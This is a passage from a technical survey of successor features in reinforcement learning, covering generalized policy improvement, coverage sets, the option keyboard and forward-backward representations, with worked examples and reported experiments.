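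The version that recomputed its successor table from a one-step model solved the detour but failed when the best policy changed. A third version, which stored its past transitions and replayed them between choices, handled both. For each replayed move from s to s′, it updated its predictions assuming it would take the best action in s′ under the current rewards. With 10,000 replayed samples, it found its way to the larger reward that the other versions had missed. With too few samples, it could handle a simple change of reward, but not a barrier or a change of policy. With replay, the agent doesn't need new trips through the maze, but it still has to relearn its predictions, and it needs a memory of individual transitions to do so.

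When the change is local, the table can be updated with less computation. Piray and Daw use the Woodbury identity, a formula for updating the inverse of a matrix after a few of its rows have changed, which gives the new table as the old one plus a correction. If one state's transitions change, the correction is a single column multiplied by a single row. In the maze of 1,000 squares, that takes a few million operations instead of a billion. Piray and Daw note that the same method can update a successor table after a barrier appears, but that the table still describes the old policy, so the update alone does not solve the detour problem.

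Differences in dynamics can also cause problems during training. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) studied agents that learn successor measures, the extension of the successor representation to continuous states, for many policies at once. The training data came from grids whose doors and walls differed in ways the agent could not observe directly. An agent trained on one layout learned to head for the open door, but an agent trained on a mixture averaged the futures from all the layouts, and its policy was poor in every layout, including those it had seen.

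Bobrin and colleagues added a network that infers an environment's dynamics from a short stretch of experience without rewards, and the agent's predictions depend on that inference. The agent's returns were up to twice those of earlier methods, and they also improved under dynamics absent from the training data. The agent must still gather some experience in the new environment, and it must have trained on a range of related ones.

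### Other kinds of stored prediction

Successor features belong to a larger family of predictions, called general value functions, that agents can learn by TD methods. A general value function predicts the discounted sum of any chosen signal under a chosen policy. The signal, which Carvalho and colleagues call the cumulant, takes the place of reward. A robot might predict how much battery charge it will use if it drives to its dock, or how many bumps it will feel if it drives straight ahead. Successor features are general value functions that all assume the same policy and discount factor, which allows the agent to add them up. The robot's two predictions are both useful, but they assume different policies, so no weighted sum of them gives the value of either policy.

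Predictive state representations address a different problem, in which the agent cannot observe the full state. A robot in a building with identical corridors may need its history to work out where it is. The representation summarizes that history as a list of answers to "tests". A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as moving forward twice and seeing a wall each time, and the answer is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. The answers to a small set of core tests can be enough to calculate all the others. In the linear version, each answer is a weighted sum of the core answers. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) proves that linear models with k core tests can describe exactly the systems with "linear dimension" k, and *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) notes that k is never more than the number of hidden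 states.

Each test specifies its own actions, so its predicted outcome does not depend on the agent's policy. The core tests therefore provide a model that predicts the results of any course of action, but the agent still has to plan with it. Successor features avoid this planning by fixing a policy in advance.

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) combines the two ideas. For any one policy, the successor features are a linear function of the predictive state, so a single matrix describes them. The paper collects the matrices for all possible policies into one set. Given a new reward, the agent looks for the member of the set with the highest value. In the example with states A and B, the set would include the matrix for the policy of taking b and then going down, so the agent would find the 10 at once.

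Keeping the whole set of achievable futures removes the dependence on a single policy, but the set can become enormous. A world with 20 successive two-way choices has over a million fixed sequences of action. The set can be reduced because many policies are never the best for any reward. In a 3 by 3 grid with two features, the set of achievable futures from one square had only five corners, each the best choice under some reward. Even so, Brantley and colleagues found that exact computation was impractically demanding beyond small environments, and their method requires an accurate model of the environment.

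Lehnert and Littman instead looked for features that remain useful under many policies. They call a description of states reward-predictive if it is enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. Their simplest example is a 3 by 3 grid in which the agent earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. The row makes no difference, so an agent can merge the nine squares into three columns and still predict every reward. A value-predictive description only has to give the right values for one policy. It may merge two states that have the same value under random behaviour but need different actions, and an agent that relies on it may be unable to learn the best policy.

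Lehnert and Littman found that successor features can help an agent learn reward-predictive descriptions. They required the successor features of each action to be a linear function of the current features, φ(s)Fₐ, with one matrix Fₐ for each action a. They showed that learning features that meet this requirement is equivalent to learning a one-step model of how the features change. The argument is the one for recovering the dynamics from the full table, with Fₐ in place of the table. A short feature vector can therefore support planning if the agent chose the features to meet this requirement.

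But the features depend on the rewards in the training task. If the reward in the grid moved from the right-hand column to the top row, the agent would need the row information it had discarded. Transfer works for new tasks in which the merged states remain equivalent. The dynamics of those tasks may also differ, as *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) stresses, because the agent keeps only its grouping of states and learns a new, smaller model for each task.

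### Paying for departures from a default policy

Piray and Daw proposed a way to find a new policy from a single stored table. They built on work by Emanuel Todorov in control engineering and changed the problem so that the best later choices no longer require a separate search. In the new problem the agent has a default policy, such as choosing at random, and pays a cost whenever it departs from it. On each step it receives

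r(s) − λ KL(π ‖ π_d),

where π_d is the default policy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choice probabilities are from the default ones. It is zero when they are equal. The number λ sets how much departures cost.

This cost turns the maximum in the Bellman equation into a smooth average. If the agent can choose its next state directly, the optimal value of a state becomes

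v(s) = r(s) + λ log Σ π_d(s′ | s) exp(v(s′)/λ).

The largest v(s′) dominates the sum when λ is small, so the result is then close to the maximum. Taking exponentials of both sides makes the equation linear in exp(v/λ), and the agent can solve it with one matrix inversion, just as it can for a fixed policy. Divide the states into terminal ones, where an episode ends, and the rest. The solution for the rest is

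exp(v/λ) = D P exp(r_T/λ), with D = [diag(exp(−r_N/λ)) − T_N]⁻¹.

Here r_T lists the rewards in the terminal states and r_N those in the other states. T_N contains the default probabilities of moving between non-terminal states, and P contains those of moving from non-terminal to terminal states. The notation diag(…) means a matrix with the listed numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The default representation, D, does not depend on r_T, so the agent can compute it once and reuse it whenever the rewards in the terminal states change.

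In the example with A and B, suppose the default policy chooses at random, moves carry no penalty and λ is 1. With the new rewards, the value of B is about 9.3, close to the 10 available at Y, so the agent at A chooses b 99.5% of the time. If Z is worth 6, the agent still chooses b about 96.5% of the time, whereas an ordinary successor table for the same random policy would score b at 5 and lead the agent to choose c.

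In Piray and Daw's simulations, the method found the shortest path between every pair of locations in a 10 by 10 maze. It also came close to the lowest possible cost in seven-level decision trees with random costs at each state, where looking ahead with the random-policy successor representation did worse. Both simulations used a uniform default policy.

The method finds a policy that is optimal for the altered problem, so some of the default behaviour remains. With λ = 10 instead of 1, the agent in the example chooses b only 55% of the time. A very small λ reduces this bias but produces extreme numbers. With λ = 0.1, the reward of 10 enters the calculation as e¹⁰⁰, which has 44 digits. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that exponentials of negative rewards can also make the calculation numerically unstable, especially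 in tasks with long horizons.

D includes the rewards in non-terminal states, so the agent must update D when one of them changes. The method also can't directly plan the best order in which to visit several goals. The agent can treat each goal as the end of a separate episode, or use the Woodbury identity to turn an ordinary state into a goal. It must also use that identity to handle a new barrier, because D depends on the dynamics just as M does.

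Another drawback is that the method assumes the agent can choose its next state. Piray and Daw extend it to chance transitions by first solving the problem as if the agent controlled them, then choosing the actions that come closest to that solution. They give an example where this fails. One action leads to a state where every further action has an even chance of bringing a reward of 10 or −10, and another leads to a state that is better on average. The method assumes the agent can choose to get the 10, so the agent takes the first action.

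Computing values from D also requires the transition probabilities in P, which an agent may not know. Tse and colleagues removed this obstacle by defining "default features", which combine D, P and features of the terminal states, and showing how to learn them by TD methods from experience under the default policy. In a four-room grid with four possible goals, an agent with default features could directly compute the best policy for each new set of goal rewards, given the penalty for departing from the default. Successor features guaranteed only a policy at least as good as those already stored, but they can be used when the reward changes in any state. Tse and colleagues changed only the rewards at the goals, and they caution that their comparison is not evidence against successor features in that wider setting.

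## Reusing stored policies for a new goal

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) guarantees that successor features give a policy at least as good as those already stored. An agent that uses GPI keeps the successor features of several policies, typically one for each earlier goal. When given a new goal, it compares these policies again in every state it reaches rather than settling on one.

### Scoring every action under every stored policy

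Suppose the agent has stored successor features ψᵢ(s, a) for n policies, π₁ to πₙ, and receives new reward weights w. In each state s it does the following:

1. It multiplies ψᵢ(s, a) by w for every stored policy and every action. Each product is the return the agent would get under the new goal if it took action a and then followed πᵢ.
2. For each action, it keeps the highest of the n scores.
3. It takes the action whose remaining score is highest.

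In one line, the GPI policy is

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w,

where argmax means the action that gives the largest value. With 250 stored policies, four actions and four features, a decision takes 4,000 multiplications. The work grows with the number of stored policies, but the agent never searches through future states.

GPI works with action values from any source, but without successor features the agent would have to evaluate every old policy afresh on the new task. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* questions whether this is worthwhile, since the old policies may turn out mediocre and the same effort could train a better one. With successor features, the agent only has to learn w.

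### Two guarantees

The paper proves two theorems about the GPI policy. In the first, Qᵢ(s, a) is the true value of an action under stored policy πᵢ and the new reward, and the agent's estimates of these values are wrong by at most ε. Then, for every state and action,

Qπ(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

If the estimates are exact, the GPI policy is therefore at least as good as every stored policy from every state.

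To see why, suppose the estimates are exact, and let Q_max(s, a) be the highest score of action a in state s under any stored policy. Suppose the agent takes action a, chooses its next action by GPI, and then follows the stored policy under which that next action scored highest. GPI chooses the action with the highest Q_max, which is at least the score of the action that any stored policy πᵢ would have chosen there. The agent's expected return is therefore at least Qᵢ(s, a) for every stored policy, and so at least Q_max(s, a). The same argument holds if the agent makes any number of GPI choices before switching to a stored policy. As that number grows, discounting shrinks the part of the return that depends on stored policies towards zero, so the expected return of the GPI policy itself is also at least Q_max(s, a).

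When the estimates contain errors, each of these steps can lose up to (1 + γ)ε. The discounted losses add up to at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ), and converting estimated scores back to true scores can add another ε. The total loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 40ε when γ = 0.95. Ordinary policy improvement, which uses one stored policy, has the same maximum loss.

The GPI policy can outperform every stored policy when different ones are best in different states. If one stored policy is best everywhere, GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement of that policy.

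All the stored policies may be poor for the new goal, so the paper's second theorem compares the GPI policy with the best possible one. It assumes that each stored policy πⱼ is optimal for some earlier weights wⱼ. Then

Q∗(s, a) − Qπ(s, a) ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] (φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

Here ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and a set of old ones, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector the agent can encounter. The rewards for the two sets of weights differ on any step by at most δ = φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖. Over a whole run, the value of the best policy and the value of the old policy can therefore each change by at most δ/(1 − γ). This means the old policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), and by the first theorem GPI does no worse, apart from errors. An agent should do well on a goal if it has already solved a similar one.

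Both theorems assume that the dynamics stay the same. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) adds that GPI also assumes a single decision maker. If every robot in a team switched policies at once, each robot's predictions would describe how its teammates used to behave. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption about dynamics. Its bound has an extra term for the mismatch between old and new transition probabilities, and reduces to the earlier guarantee when the two match. The bound applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which both transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features.

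### When both old policies turn back

A small example shows how GPI can miss the best policy. There are two features, γ = 0.9, and the agent starts at S. At S it can end the episode with features (1, 0), end it with (0, 1), or enter a corridor, which yields (0, 0). From the corridor it can end the episode with (0.8, 0.8) or return to S.

The agent has stored the best policy for each pure goal. Policy π₁ is optimal for w = (1, 0), and at S it ends with (1, 0). In the corridor it turns back, because returning to S and ending there earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while ending in the corridor would earn 0.8. Policy π₂ does the same for the other feature. The table gives each step's successor features and the better of its two scores under each of two new goals.

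| First step, then the stored policy | Features under π₁ | Features under π₂ | Best score, w = (1, 1) | Best score, w = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At S, end with (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| At S, end with (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| At S, enter the corridor | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| In the corridor, end with (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 | −1.6 |
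| In the corridor, return to S | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | −0.9 |

With equal weights on both features, w = (1, 1), the GPI agent ends the episode at S and earns 1. The best policy enters the corridor and ends the episode there, which is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. The GPI agent would do the same if it started in the corridor. But at S, it computes the value of entering by assuming that it will then follow π₁ or π₂, and both turn back. Its choice therefore still depends on old behaviour, even with a second stored policy.

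GPI with the same two policies is also optimal when both features are penalised, with w = (−1, −1). Each stored policy ends the episode at S and earns −1. The GPI agent enters the corridor, because a later penalty is discounted more, and then returns to S for the same reason. It goes back and forth forever and earns 0, the best possible return. Neither stored policy ever enters the corridor from S, so alternating between them could not produce this behaviour.

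For w = (1, 1), the second theorem gives a very loose bound. The longest feature vector is (0.8, 0.8), with length 1.13, and the nearest old weights are 1 away from w. Since 2/(1 − γ) is 20, the theorem limits the loss to about 22.6. The actual loss is 0.44, and no policy in this environment can earn more than 1.6 from any state. The bound is loose because it allows the rewards for the old and new goals to differ by the maximum amount on every step forever, whereas this agent collects features at most once.

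*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) reports the same kind of failure in simulated bodies. Each of two base goals gave a reward of 1 in its own region and 0.75 in a region they shared. When each goal had a weight of one half, the reward was 0.75 in the shared region and 0.5 in each of the others. Under GPI, a point mass and a jointed arm mostly headed for one of the 0.5 regions, but a simulated ant almost always reached the shared one, even though the tasks were designed to provoke the failure. GPI also did well when the two base goals conflicted, such as going left and going right, because the best compromise was then close to one of the old policies.

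Hunt and colleagues proposed starting with the average of the two policies' action values. This average is too optimistic, since it would be correct only if the agent could earn both optimal returns at once. Their method therefore subtracts a learned estimate of how much the two policies will disagree later on. In principle, this recovers the best policy for any mixture of the two goals. But the agent must learn a correction for each pair of policies that covers every possible mixture, and this becomes much harder with more than two goals.

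### Four rooms and a robot arm

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* tested GPI over a sequence of goals in a simulated four-room building. The agent started in one room and had to reach a goal region in the farthest one. On the way it could pick up 12 objects of three classes. Reaching the goal always gave a reward of 1, while the reward for each class was a random number between −1 and 1 that changed every 20,000 transitions. The run had 250 such tasks, or five million transitions.

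Whenever the task changed, the agent stored its successor features and began learning a new set. It also kept correcting whichever stored set had determined its latest action, because GPI favours actions whose values are overestimated. The main comparison was with probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier transfer method. That method starts each episode by choosing a policy, favouring those that have scored well on the current task, and mixes that policy's actions with those of the policy it is learning. It therefore has to try old policies to learn which are useful, while GPI can evaluate them all once the weights have been estimated.

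The average return with successor features and GPI was more than double that of probabilistic policy reuse, whose return was about twice that of Q-learning, a standard model-free method that learned each task from scratch. These returns reflect both the immediate benefit of GPI and continued learning during each task, so they do not measure how good the GPI policy was at the moment the goal changed. The agent also received a signal whenever the task changed and could store an unlimited number of policies.

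In one version, the researchers gave the agent features that predicted the rewards exactly. In others, the agent learned its features from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks. The versions with learned features reached good performance sooner, possibly because the exact features are zero almost everywhere, while the learned ones vary over most of the space and so give the agent something to learn from on nearly every step.

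A second experiment used a simulated arm with two joints and 12 target positions. The agent trained on only four of the targets and used neural networks instead of the simpler function from the four-rooms experiment. Its return on each training target quickly became near-optimal. While it practised on one target, its performance also improved on all the others, including the eight for which it never learned a policy.

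The eight test targets were not entirely new to the agent, however, because the features were the negative distances from the tip of the arm to all 12 targets. During training, the agent therefore also learned how each policy would move the arm relative to the test targets. For each test target, the researchers supplied weights of 1 for that target's feature and 0 for the others. The experiment shows that GPI can reuse four policies for goals that the features already describe, but it does not test targets missing from the features.

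### Which policies to store

In the corridor example, the agent would have done better to store just one policy instead of two: the best policy for w = (1, 1), which enters the corridor and ends there. This policy's successor features for entering are (0.72, 0.72), and those for the two endings at S are (1, 0) and (0, 1) as before. Using GPI, the agent would then earn the highest possible return from S for any nonnegative weights.

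*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the agent store a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those of every policy already stored. When memory is full, the new policy replaces the stored one with the nearest weights. By the second theorem, a set of policies whose weights cover the space densely enough limits the loss on every goal. But that can take far more policies than necessary. In the corridor environment, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, using the theorem to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 would take about 160 policies.

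Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, built a set of policies by repeatedly finding the reward weights for which the best stored policy has the lowest return, training an optimal policy for those weights, and adding it to the set. The worst-case return rises with every addition until no new policy can raise it. They analysed the set-max policy, which picks the stored policy with the highest expected return at the start and follows it throughout. GPI is always at least as good as this simpler rule, so a guarantee for the set-max policy also holds for GPI.

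However, the algorithm targets only worst-case performance. If one goal allows only a low return under any policy, the algorithm stops once it has solved that goal, even if the agent could still do much better on others.

In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) call the set of policies that GPI combines a "behaviour basis" and look for one that works for every goal the features can express. Their basis has one policy per feature, trained with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others, so it learns to collect one thing while avoiding the rest. They prove that GPI over these policies earns the highest possible total reward for any feature weights, including negative ones.

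The proof requires deterministic dynamics and features that the agent can collect independently. Each feature must also be either zero or a fixed positive amount, which rules out the corridor example. The theorem concerns the undiscounted total, which is the same whether the agent collects everything quickly or by a roundabout route.

Alver and Precup tested the idea in a 10 by 10 grid with five red and five green items. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and the 17 goals excluded any that penalized both colours. Two policies that each sought one colour and avoided the other were enough for good returns on all 17 goals, and adding up to three more policies made no difference. Two policies that each sought one colour and ignored the other, the kind earlier studies had used by default, failed on goals that rewarded one colour and penalized the other. A policy that ignores green items picks some up on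 its way to red ones, so its predictions include green items that the new goal penalizes. Sets built by the worst-case method and by two other methods designed to produce varied policies did not consistently get good returns on all the goals either.

Alver and Precup settled for the undiscounted total because they took the second theorem to imply that optimal behaviour would require a stored policy for each of the infinitely many possible w. Fewer are needed, because many weights share the same best policy. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) used this fact in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* to build finite sets of policies that give optimal transfer.

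The convex coverage set is borrowed from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents that must balance several rewards. If each feature counts as a separate objective, a policy's successor features are its returns on all the objectives. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every permitted weighting of the objectives. From S in the corridor environment, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, three policies form such a set. Their expected features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.72, 0.72), and the last is best whenever neither weight exceeds 0.72.

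Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds the set one policy at a time. In the corridor environment, it would first train a policy for each extreme goal, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The return of the best stored policy is then the larger of the two weights. A plot of this return against the first weight is a V with its corner at (0.5, 0.5), where the return is 0.5. A theorem from 1988 shows that the largest gap between the best stored policy and the optimum always lies at such a corner, so the algorithm would train next on (0.5, 0.5). It would find the corridor policy, which earns 0.72. The new corners lie at (0.72, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.72). Training on these two goals would find no better policy, so the algorithm would stop after five training runs with three policies.

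When there are several corners, SFOLS starts with the one that could bring the largest improvement. It calculates an upper limit on that improvement from the goals it has already solved. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the first two training runs do not rule out a policy with features (1, 1), which would earn 1, so the possible improvement is 0.5, while the true improvement is 0.22. The estimate affects only the order of training, because the algorithm eventually checks every corner.

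Once the set is complete, GPI achieves the best possible expected return from the starting states for every permitted goal, with no further training. This is because the set contains an optimal policy for each goal, and GPI is at least as good as any policy in the set. The set-max policy would do equally well at that point, so GPI is more useful while the set is incomplete.

The guarantee assumes that each training run finds an optimal policy, though near-optimal policies still give a near-complete set. The guarantee also covers only non-negative weights, so a goal that penalizes a feature is covered only if the list of features also contains the negative of that feature. Alegre and colleagues justify this restriction by noting that rescaling the rewards does not change the best policy, but rescaling by a positive number cannot change the sign of a weight.

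*Deep Sea Treasure* is a standard test in which a submarine must balance the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. After three rounds, SFOLS had stored three policies, and by applying GPI to them the agent recovered every policy in the complete coverage set. In a simulated arm with four targets, SFOLS solved the problem after five rounds, while the worst-case method and random choice of training goals had not matched it after 15. In a version of the four rooms, the worst-case method did better for the first five rounds, then stopped improving. The n independent policies did poorly there, probably because the test used discounted returns.

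Alegre and colleagues also changed the arm's goal at random every 10,000 steps, without telling the agent in advance. The policies from SFOLS always gave returns similar to or higher than those of the other methods. A deep Q-network had difficulty adapting its action values after each change. The comparison favours the stored policies in one respect, because they had already had 15 rounds of training.

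According to *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a main limitation of successor features is still that they do not directly give an optimal policy for an arbitrary new reward. A coverage set removes this limitation for rewards that are permitted weighted sums of the features, but the agent needs a full training run for every policy in the set.

### Weights that change from state to state

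Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that the number of policies in a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. They reduced the number of policies by letting the weights that the agent passes to GPI vary between states.

This builds on a method from *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021). An option is a course of action with its own rule for when to stop, such as walking to a door. The paper compares basic options to piano keys and combinations to chords. An agent that can walk and can grasp an object should be able to do both at once without learning a new skill.

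Barreto and colleagues combine skills by combining their goals rather than their movements. If an agent knows two ways of grasping a cup, a mixture of the two movements may miss the cup, even though both have the same goal. They therefore represent each skill, or option, by a cumulant, a signal that the agent maximizes as if it were reward. Adding the cumulants for walking and grasping favours doing both, while subtracting the grasping cumulant from the walking one favours walking with empty hands.

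For d basic options, the agent learns d² value functions, one for each option's behaviour under each option's cumulant. GPI can then approximate the option for any weighted combination of the cumulants without more learning. Stopping is an extra action with a bonus, and the option ends when this bonus exceeds the best return from continuing. A separate learner, the "player", chooses a set of weights, waits until the resulting option ends, and chooses again. The player can learn which weights to use for its task with any ordinary reinforcement learning method. Barreto and colleagues tested the system on a resource management problem and a simulated four-legged robot.

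The keyboard solves the corridor problem using the same two policies with which GPI failed. If the player chooses weights of (−1, −1) at S, the agent enters the corridor, as the table shows. If the player then switches to (1, 1), the agent ends the episode there with features (0.8, 0.8), for a return of 1.44 under the real goal, w = (1, 1). The weights at S are a control signal that happens to produce the right action, not a description of the goal, and the player must have learned to choose them.

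The choice of basic options still matters. Early versions relied on hand-designed options. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* instead derives them from the successor representation, using mutually orthogonal directions in the agent's predictions, but these options are not guaranteed to produce optimal behaviour for a family of goals.

Alegre and colleagues provide such a guarantee with Option Keyboard Basis. The method starts with one policy, for example the one for equal weights, and trains a meta-policy that maps the current state and goal to the weights for GPI. It then searches for goals on which some action would lead to more reward than the one GPI selects with those weights. If it finds any, it trains a new base policy for one of them, removes policies that have become redundant, and trains the meta-policy again. It stops when it finds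 no such goal.

At that point the keyboard is optimal for every non-negative weighting of the features, and it never needs more base policies than the smallest coverage set contains. The proof assumes that training always finds an optimal base policy, and finds the right meta-policy whenever one exists. Alegre and colleagues used neural networks and checked for better actions on a sample of past experience, so their experiments only approximate these conditions.

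In the comparison with SFOLS, both methods had the same number of interactions with the environment per round, but the new method had to use half of its interactions for the meta-policy. In *Minecart*, where a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, it came close to the best possible returns with two or three base policies. It also did better than SFOLS in a motorway driving simulation. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, its advantage over SFOLS grew as the number of target locations, and so of features, rose from two to eight. Its total computing time was similar to or lower than that of the other methods, because the agent had fewer policies to train and compare.

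An agent that can change its weights as it acts can also pursue some goals that no fixed weighting can express. In one test, the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other type. It had learned its base policies on ordinary weighted goals, and then learned a new meta-policy for this task. It succeeded sooner than an agent that used Alver and Precup's independent policies. A deep Q-network that learned from scratch failed, but one eventually learned Alver and Precup's version of the task, so the failure probably depends on the set-up and the length of training.

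The keyboard can represent the best policy for such a goal whenever, in every state, that policy agrees with the best policy for some fixed weighting. Alegre and colleagues construct a case it cannot handle. Suppose four actions end the episode with features (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the last is best for the real goal. Since (1, 1) is the average of the other three, at least one of them scores higher under any weights the meta-policy could choose, so the agent never takes the fourth action.

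## Training one agent for every reward

Coverage sets and the option keyboard need a separate training run for every stored policy. A single neural network can replace the stored policies if it takes the goal as an input, along with the state and the action. The network trains on many goals, so what it learns about one goal can improve its predictions for similar ones. When given a new goal, the agent uses the network's predictions for that goal instead of comparing stored policies.

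### Reward weights as an input

Borsa and colleagues took this step in 2019 with universal successor features. As Di Ventura and colleagues describe the method, it labels each policy by the reward weights for which that policy is optimal. The network computes ψ(s, a, w), the successor features of the policy labelled w, and that policy is

π_w(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, w) · w.

The weights specify which policy's future ψ predicts, and they are used again outside ψ to score that future. If the predictions are exact, π_w always takes the action that maximizes its own action values. Policy improvement then can't change π_w, and its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so π_w is optimal for w.

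In the corridor environment from the previous section, generalized policy improvement (GPI) missed the best policy for w = (1, 1) because both stored policies would turn back. This error cannot occur with exact universal successor features, because their predictions for (1, 1) must describe that best policy, which ends the episode in the corridor.

The agent trains the network on randomly drawn reward weights w, which serve as practice goals. For each observed transition from s to s′, the update moves ψ(s, a, w) towards φ + γψ(s′, a′, w), where a′ is the action π_w would take in s′. The agent can learn from these transitions without having followed π_w.

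The guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features φ, and someone must choose or learn those features beforehand. In the obvious scheme, an agent that should be able to reach any point on a floor would need one feature for each point.

### Predicting regions instead of features

Counting visits to each point doesn't work on a continuous floor either, so the successor measure counts time spent in regions instead. For a region X,

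M(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent is in X at step t),

where the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For the region that contains every state, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), like a row of the successor table.

A network can store the successor measure as a density m(s, a, s⁺) relative to ρ, the distribution of states in the training data. Suppose 10% of the data comes from one region and the agent expects to spend 4 discounted steps there. The average density in that region is then 4/0.1 = 40. The value of an action is an average over the data:

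Q(s, a) = E[m(s, a, s⁺) r(s⁺)], with s⁺ drawn from ρ.

This needs no features and doesn't restrict the reward. But the density is still specific to one policy, and the agent has to average over many states s⁺ to value each action.

### The forward-backward factorization

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, dealt with both problems by writing the density as a product of two vectors. For rewards that depend only on the state, the forward-backward (FB) representation is

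M(s, a, ds⁺) = F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ρ(ds⁺),

where ds⁺ stands for a very small region around s⁺. F and B are neural networks that each output d numbers. The forward vector F summarizes where the agent will go from s, and the backward vector B describes s⁺ as a place to arrive at. If their product is large, the agent will spend a lot of time near s⁺. The third input to F, the goal code z, is also a list of d numbers, and it selects the policy:

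π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z) · z.

When someone specifies a reward r, the agent computes its code by averaging over the data:

z_r = E[r(s) B(s)], with s drawn from ρ.

It then follows the policy for that code. To see why this works, substitute the factorization into the formula for action values. F does not depend on s⁺, so it comes out of the average:

Q(s, a) = E[F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) r(s⁺)] = F(s, a, z) · z_r.

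This is the value of policy π_z under reward r. If z = z_r, the value becomes F(s, a, z) · z, which π_z chooses actions to maximize. The policy again maximizes its own action values, so it is optimal. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the factorization is exact for every z, this procedure gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward function.

In a small world, an exact factorization can be written by hand. Let d be the number of states, and let B(s) have 1/ρ(s) in the entry for s and zeros elsewhere. The code z_r is then the list of rewards, and F(s, a, z) is a row of the successor table for the best policy under that list. In the earlier example, going up from state B led to X, going down led to Y, and a different first step led to Z. When the rewards at X, Y and Z changed to 0, 10 and 4, an agent with one old successor table earned 4. With the exact factorization, the new code contains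 those three rewards, and F predicts that the agent will go to state B and then down to Y, where it earns 10.

But F must then already contain the best policy for every possible list of rewards. The agent does no planning when it receives a goal because it did the equivalent work for all goals during training.

### Training on made-up goals

The factorization must satisfy a Bellman equation: the density from (s, a) equals the density of the next state plus γ times the density from there. The training loss measures the squared gap between the two sides. In the version that Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, use, which starts counting at the next state, it is

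L(F, B) = E[(F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γF̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z) · B(s′)],

apart from a constant. Here (s, a, s′) is an observed transition, a′ is the action of π_z in s′, and s⁺ is another state drawn independently from the data. F̄ and B̄ are copies of the networks that change more slowly.

The first term makes predictions from successive states consistent, but setting every prediction to zero would minimize it. The last term prevents this by raising the prediction for the state the agent has just reached. It comes from the density of the next state, P(s′ | s, a)/ρ(s′). This ratio is unknown, but averaging it over ρ cancels the denominator and leaves an average over observed next states.

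One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of transitions, a separate batch of states s⁺ and some random codes z.
2. For each next state s′ and code z, find the action a′ that maximizes F(s′, a′, z) · z. If actions are continuous, train another network to approximate this choice.
3. Adjust F and B to reduce the loss. An additional term keeps the components of B uncorrelated and of similar size, because doubling F and halving B would leave their product unchanged.
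4. Move the slow copies a little towards the current networks, then repeat.

The transitions can come from an existing dataset, or the agent can collect them by following π_z for random codes. No step uses a reward from the environment.

After training, the code for reaching a state g is B(g). Subtracting a multiple of B(h) makes the agent avoid a state h on the way. With the code B(g₁) + B(g₂), the agent goes to the nearer of two goals. Adding the two goals' action values would not do this in general, because an agent that heads for one goal may give up the other. Adding codes works because F receives the summed code as an input and predicts the future of a new policy.

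Touati and Ollivier tested these uses in two mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. They compared FB with deep Q-networks (DQN) that took the goal as an input. In Ms. Pacman, DQN failed until they added hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. The success rate of FB rose with d, and at the best d it matched these specialized methods. The trained DQN agents could not handle goals with forbidden states or two targets. Touati and Ollivier showed example paths for these goals but gave no success rates.

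### What a short code leaves out

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that for an exact factorization, the code length d must be at least the number of state-action pairs when B describes such pairs. In continuous spaces, d must be infinite. Practical systems use codes of perhaps 50 to 250 numbers, so they can only approximate the successor measure.

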